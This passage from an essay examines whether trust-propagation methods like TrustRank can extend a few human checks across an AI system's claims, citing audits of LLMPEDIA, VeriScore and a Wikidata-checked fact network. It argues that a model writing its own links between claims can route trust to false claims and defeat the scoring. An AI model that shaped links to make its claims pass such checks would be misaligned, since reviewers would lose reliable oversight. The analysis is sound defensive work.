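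Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their teacher was a simple rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. Neighbours were paraphrases of the same review. The table gives the worst result from five training runs, with limits calculated from the formula above.

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Disagreement (u) | c | Limit from the formula | Student's error |
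|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 0.85 | 9% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones, where correct labels spread less well to the mislabelled reviews. It also labelled reviews that the rule could not, with error rates of 16 per cent on negative reviews and 29 per cent on positive ones. This second result is the best argument here for spreading labels, because even a crude rule about two words produced useful labels for reviews containing neither word.

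Whether AI claims would behave like the negative reviews depends on how their errors are distributed. Scattered errors, such as one wrong date among many right ones, would have correct neighbours, while a misconception that a model repeats in many wordings would have neighbours that are also false.

### Recent measurements on AI claims

It is hard to find published experiments that spread a few human labels across language models' claims and measure the errors at each distance from those labels. The closest figures come from *LLMPEDIA* (2026), in which language models write encyclopedia articles from what they learnt in training, moving outward from one subject to the next. An audit compared 20,092 of the claims with Wikipedia and selected websites, and the share that this evidence confirmed fell from 94 to 56 per cent as the subjects got further from the start.

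The fall in confirmed claims resembles the decay that trust dampening assumes, but the share of claims found to be false stayed below 2 per cent throughout. The other unconfirmed claims were unverifiable, mostly because Wikipedia has so little on obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model does not assert more falsehoods further out. The figures don't quite establish that, because more than 40 per cent of claims at the greatest distance were unverifiable, and nobody knows how many of those were false. They do show that a lack of evidence can lower the share of confirmed claims, much as it can lower a TrustRank score.

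Another approach is to check every step. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) started from a few reliable facts, such as which studio developed the game Minecraft, and had a language model propose more facts about everything mentioned so far. A separate program looked up each proposal in Wikidata, a public database, and dropped any it could not verify. This left 432,562 facts about 100,015 things. A false claim can enter such a network only if the database is wrong, but the network also cannot contain anything the database lacks.

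Automatic checkers that search the web cover more claims but make more mistakes. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people audited one such checker, VeriScore. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97 per cent of its "supported" verdicts but only 65 per cent of its "unsupported" ones. For verdicts based on Wikipedia, the figures were 76 and 78 per cent.

VeriScore would therefore be better at accepting claims than at rejecting them. If it replaced the reviewer in the four-claim example, about a third of its removals might be mistakes like the removal of A. That removal doubled the false claim's score and left a true claim with a score of zero.

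### Who writes the links

Under TrustRank, the limit on an attacker's gain depends on F, the trust that honest pages send over attack links. On the web, a spammer had to get those links from somebody else. With AI claims, one model may write both the claims and the links between them, and then no honest party controls which links lead from the checked claims to the false ones.

Suppose a person has checked one claim, and a model lists ten others as following from it. If one of the ten is false, F is 0.015, and false claims can receive at most 8.5 per cent of all the trust. If nine are false, F is 0.135, and the limit rises to 76.5 per cent. The formula is correct in both cases, but F depends on which claims the model lists.

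This can happen even if the model has no bad intentions. The mistake that led it to claim X may also lead it to claim that X follows from V. Its bad links would then lead to its bad claims much more often than by chance, which is the opposite of approximate isolation. This is an inference from the mathematics, and none of the experiments described above tests it. The danger would be much smaller if a model's mistakes about links were unrelated to its mistakes about claims.

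Having people, or programs independent of the model, verify the links as well as the claims would restore the honest party that the limit depends on, but it saves work only if a link is easier to check than a claim. Connecting 1,000 unchecked claims to a single seed takes at least 1,000 links, and if each claim has ten links, there are ten times as many to check.

Links between claims are sometimes much easier to check than the claims themselves. A program can verify each step of a formal proof without understanding the subject, and a person can often see that a calculation follows from its inputs without knowing where the inputs came from. People can then concentrate on checking the starting points. But judging whether a medical study supports a claim may take longer than judging the claim itself, at least for a doctor who already knows the answer.

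Checking a random sample of links takes far less work than checking them all, and would provide an estimate of the error rate, which TrustRank's designers never had. If reviewers check 100 random links and find five bad ones, the true rate is probably between 2 and 11 per cent. That range is still wide. If errors are independent, the chance that every link in a chain of ten is sound is 82 per cent at the lower rate and 31 per cent at the higher one. A sample also provides little information about the risk from an attacker who needs only one bad link in the right place.

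A second model is cheaper than a person, but it helps only as far as its errors differ from those of the first.

### What the scores could be used for

The case for propagation is strongest when a person makes the final decision. Reviewers cannot read everything, but they can use a ranking to decide where to start. In the four-claim example, checking A is more useful than checking B, because B depends on A and a mistake in A would undermine both. A ranking could save reviewers time, as SybilRank did for Tuenti's inspectors, even if many of the claims' scores were wrong.

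Reviewers who followed only the ranking would miss some errors. A false claim with many links from true ones looks safe, and a model that writes its own links may produce many such claims. Reviewers would have to check a random sample of claims from every part of the ranking to find out how many there are.

TrustRank gives a claim a score of zero if no path leads to it from a seed, whether the claim is nonsense or a new discovery. If the example had a fifth claim that was true but unconnected, it would rank below the false claim X. Label propagation gives such a claim no value, because a walk from it never reaches a label. This matters more for AI claims than it did for web pages, because a claim that nobody has connected to anything already known may be the one that most needs a reviewer.

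People who read an AI system's answers would also want to know how likely each claim is to be true, which the scores don't measure. In the example, B scores 0.054 whether its links are valid deductions, which would make it certain, or only similarities, which would leave it open. Reviewers could turn scores into probabilities by dividing the ranking into groups and checking some claims from each, as Tuenti's inspectors did with accounts. With 20 groups and 100 claims from each, they would have to make 2,000 checks, and repeat them whenever a new model or a new way of drawing the links changed what the scores meant.
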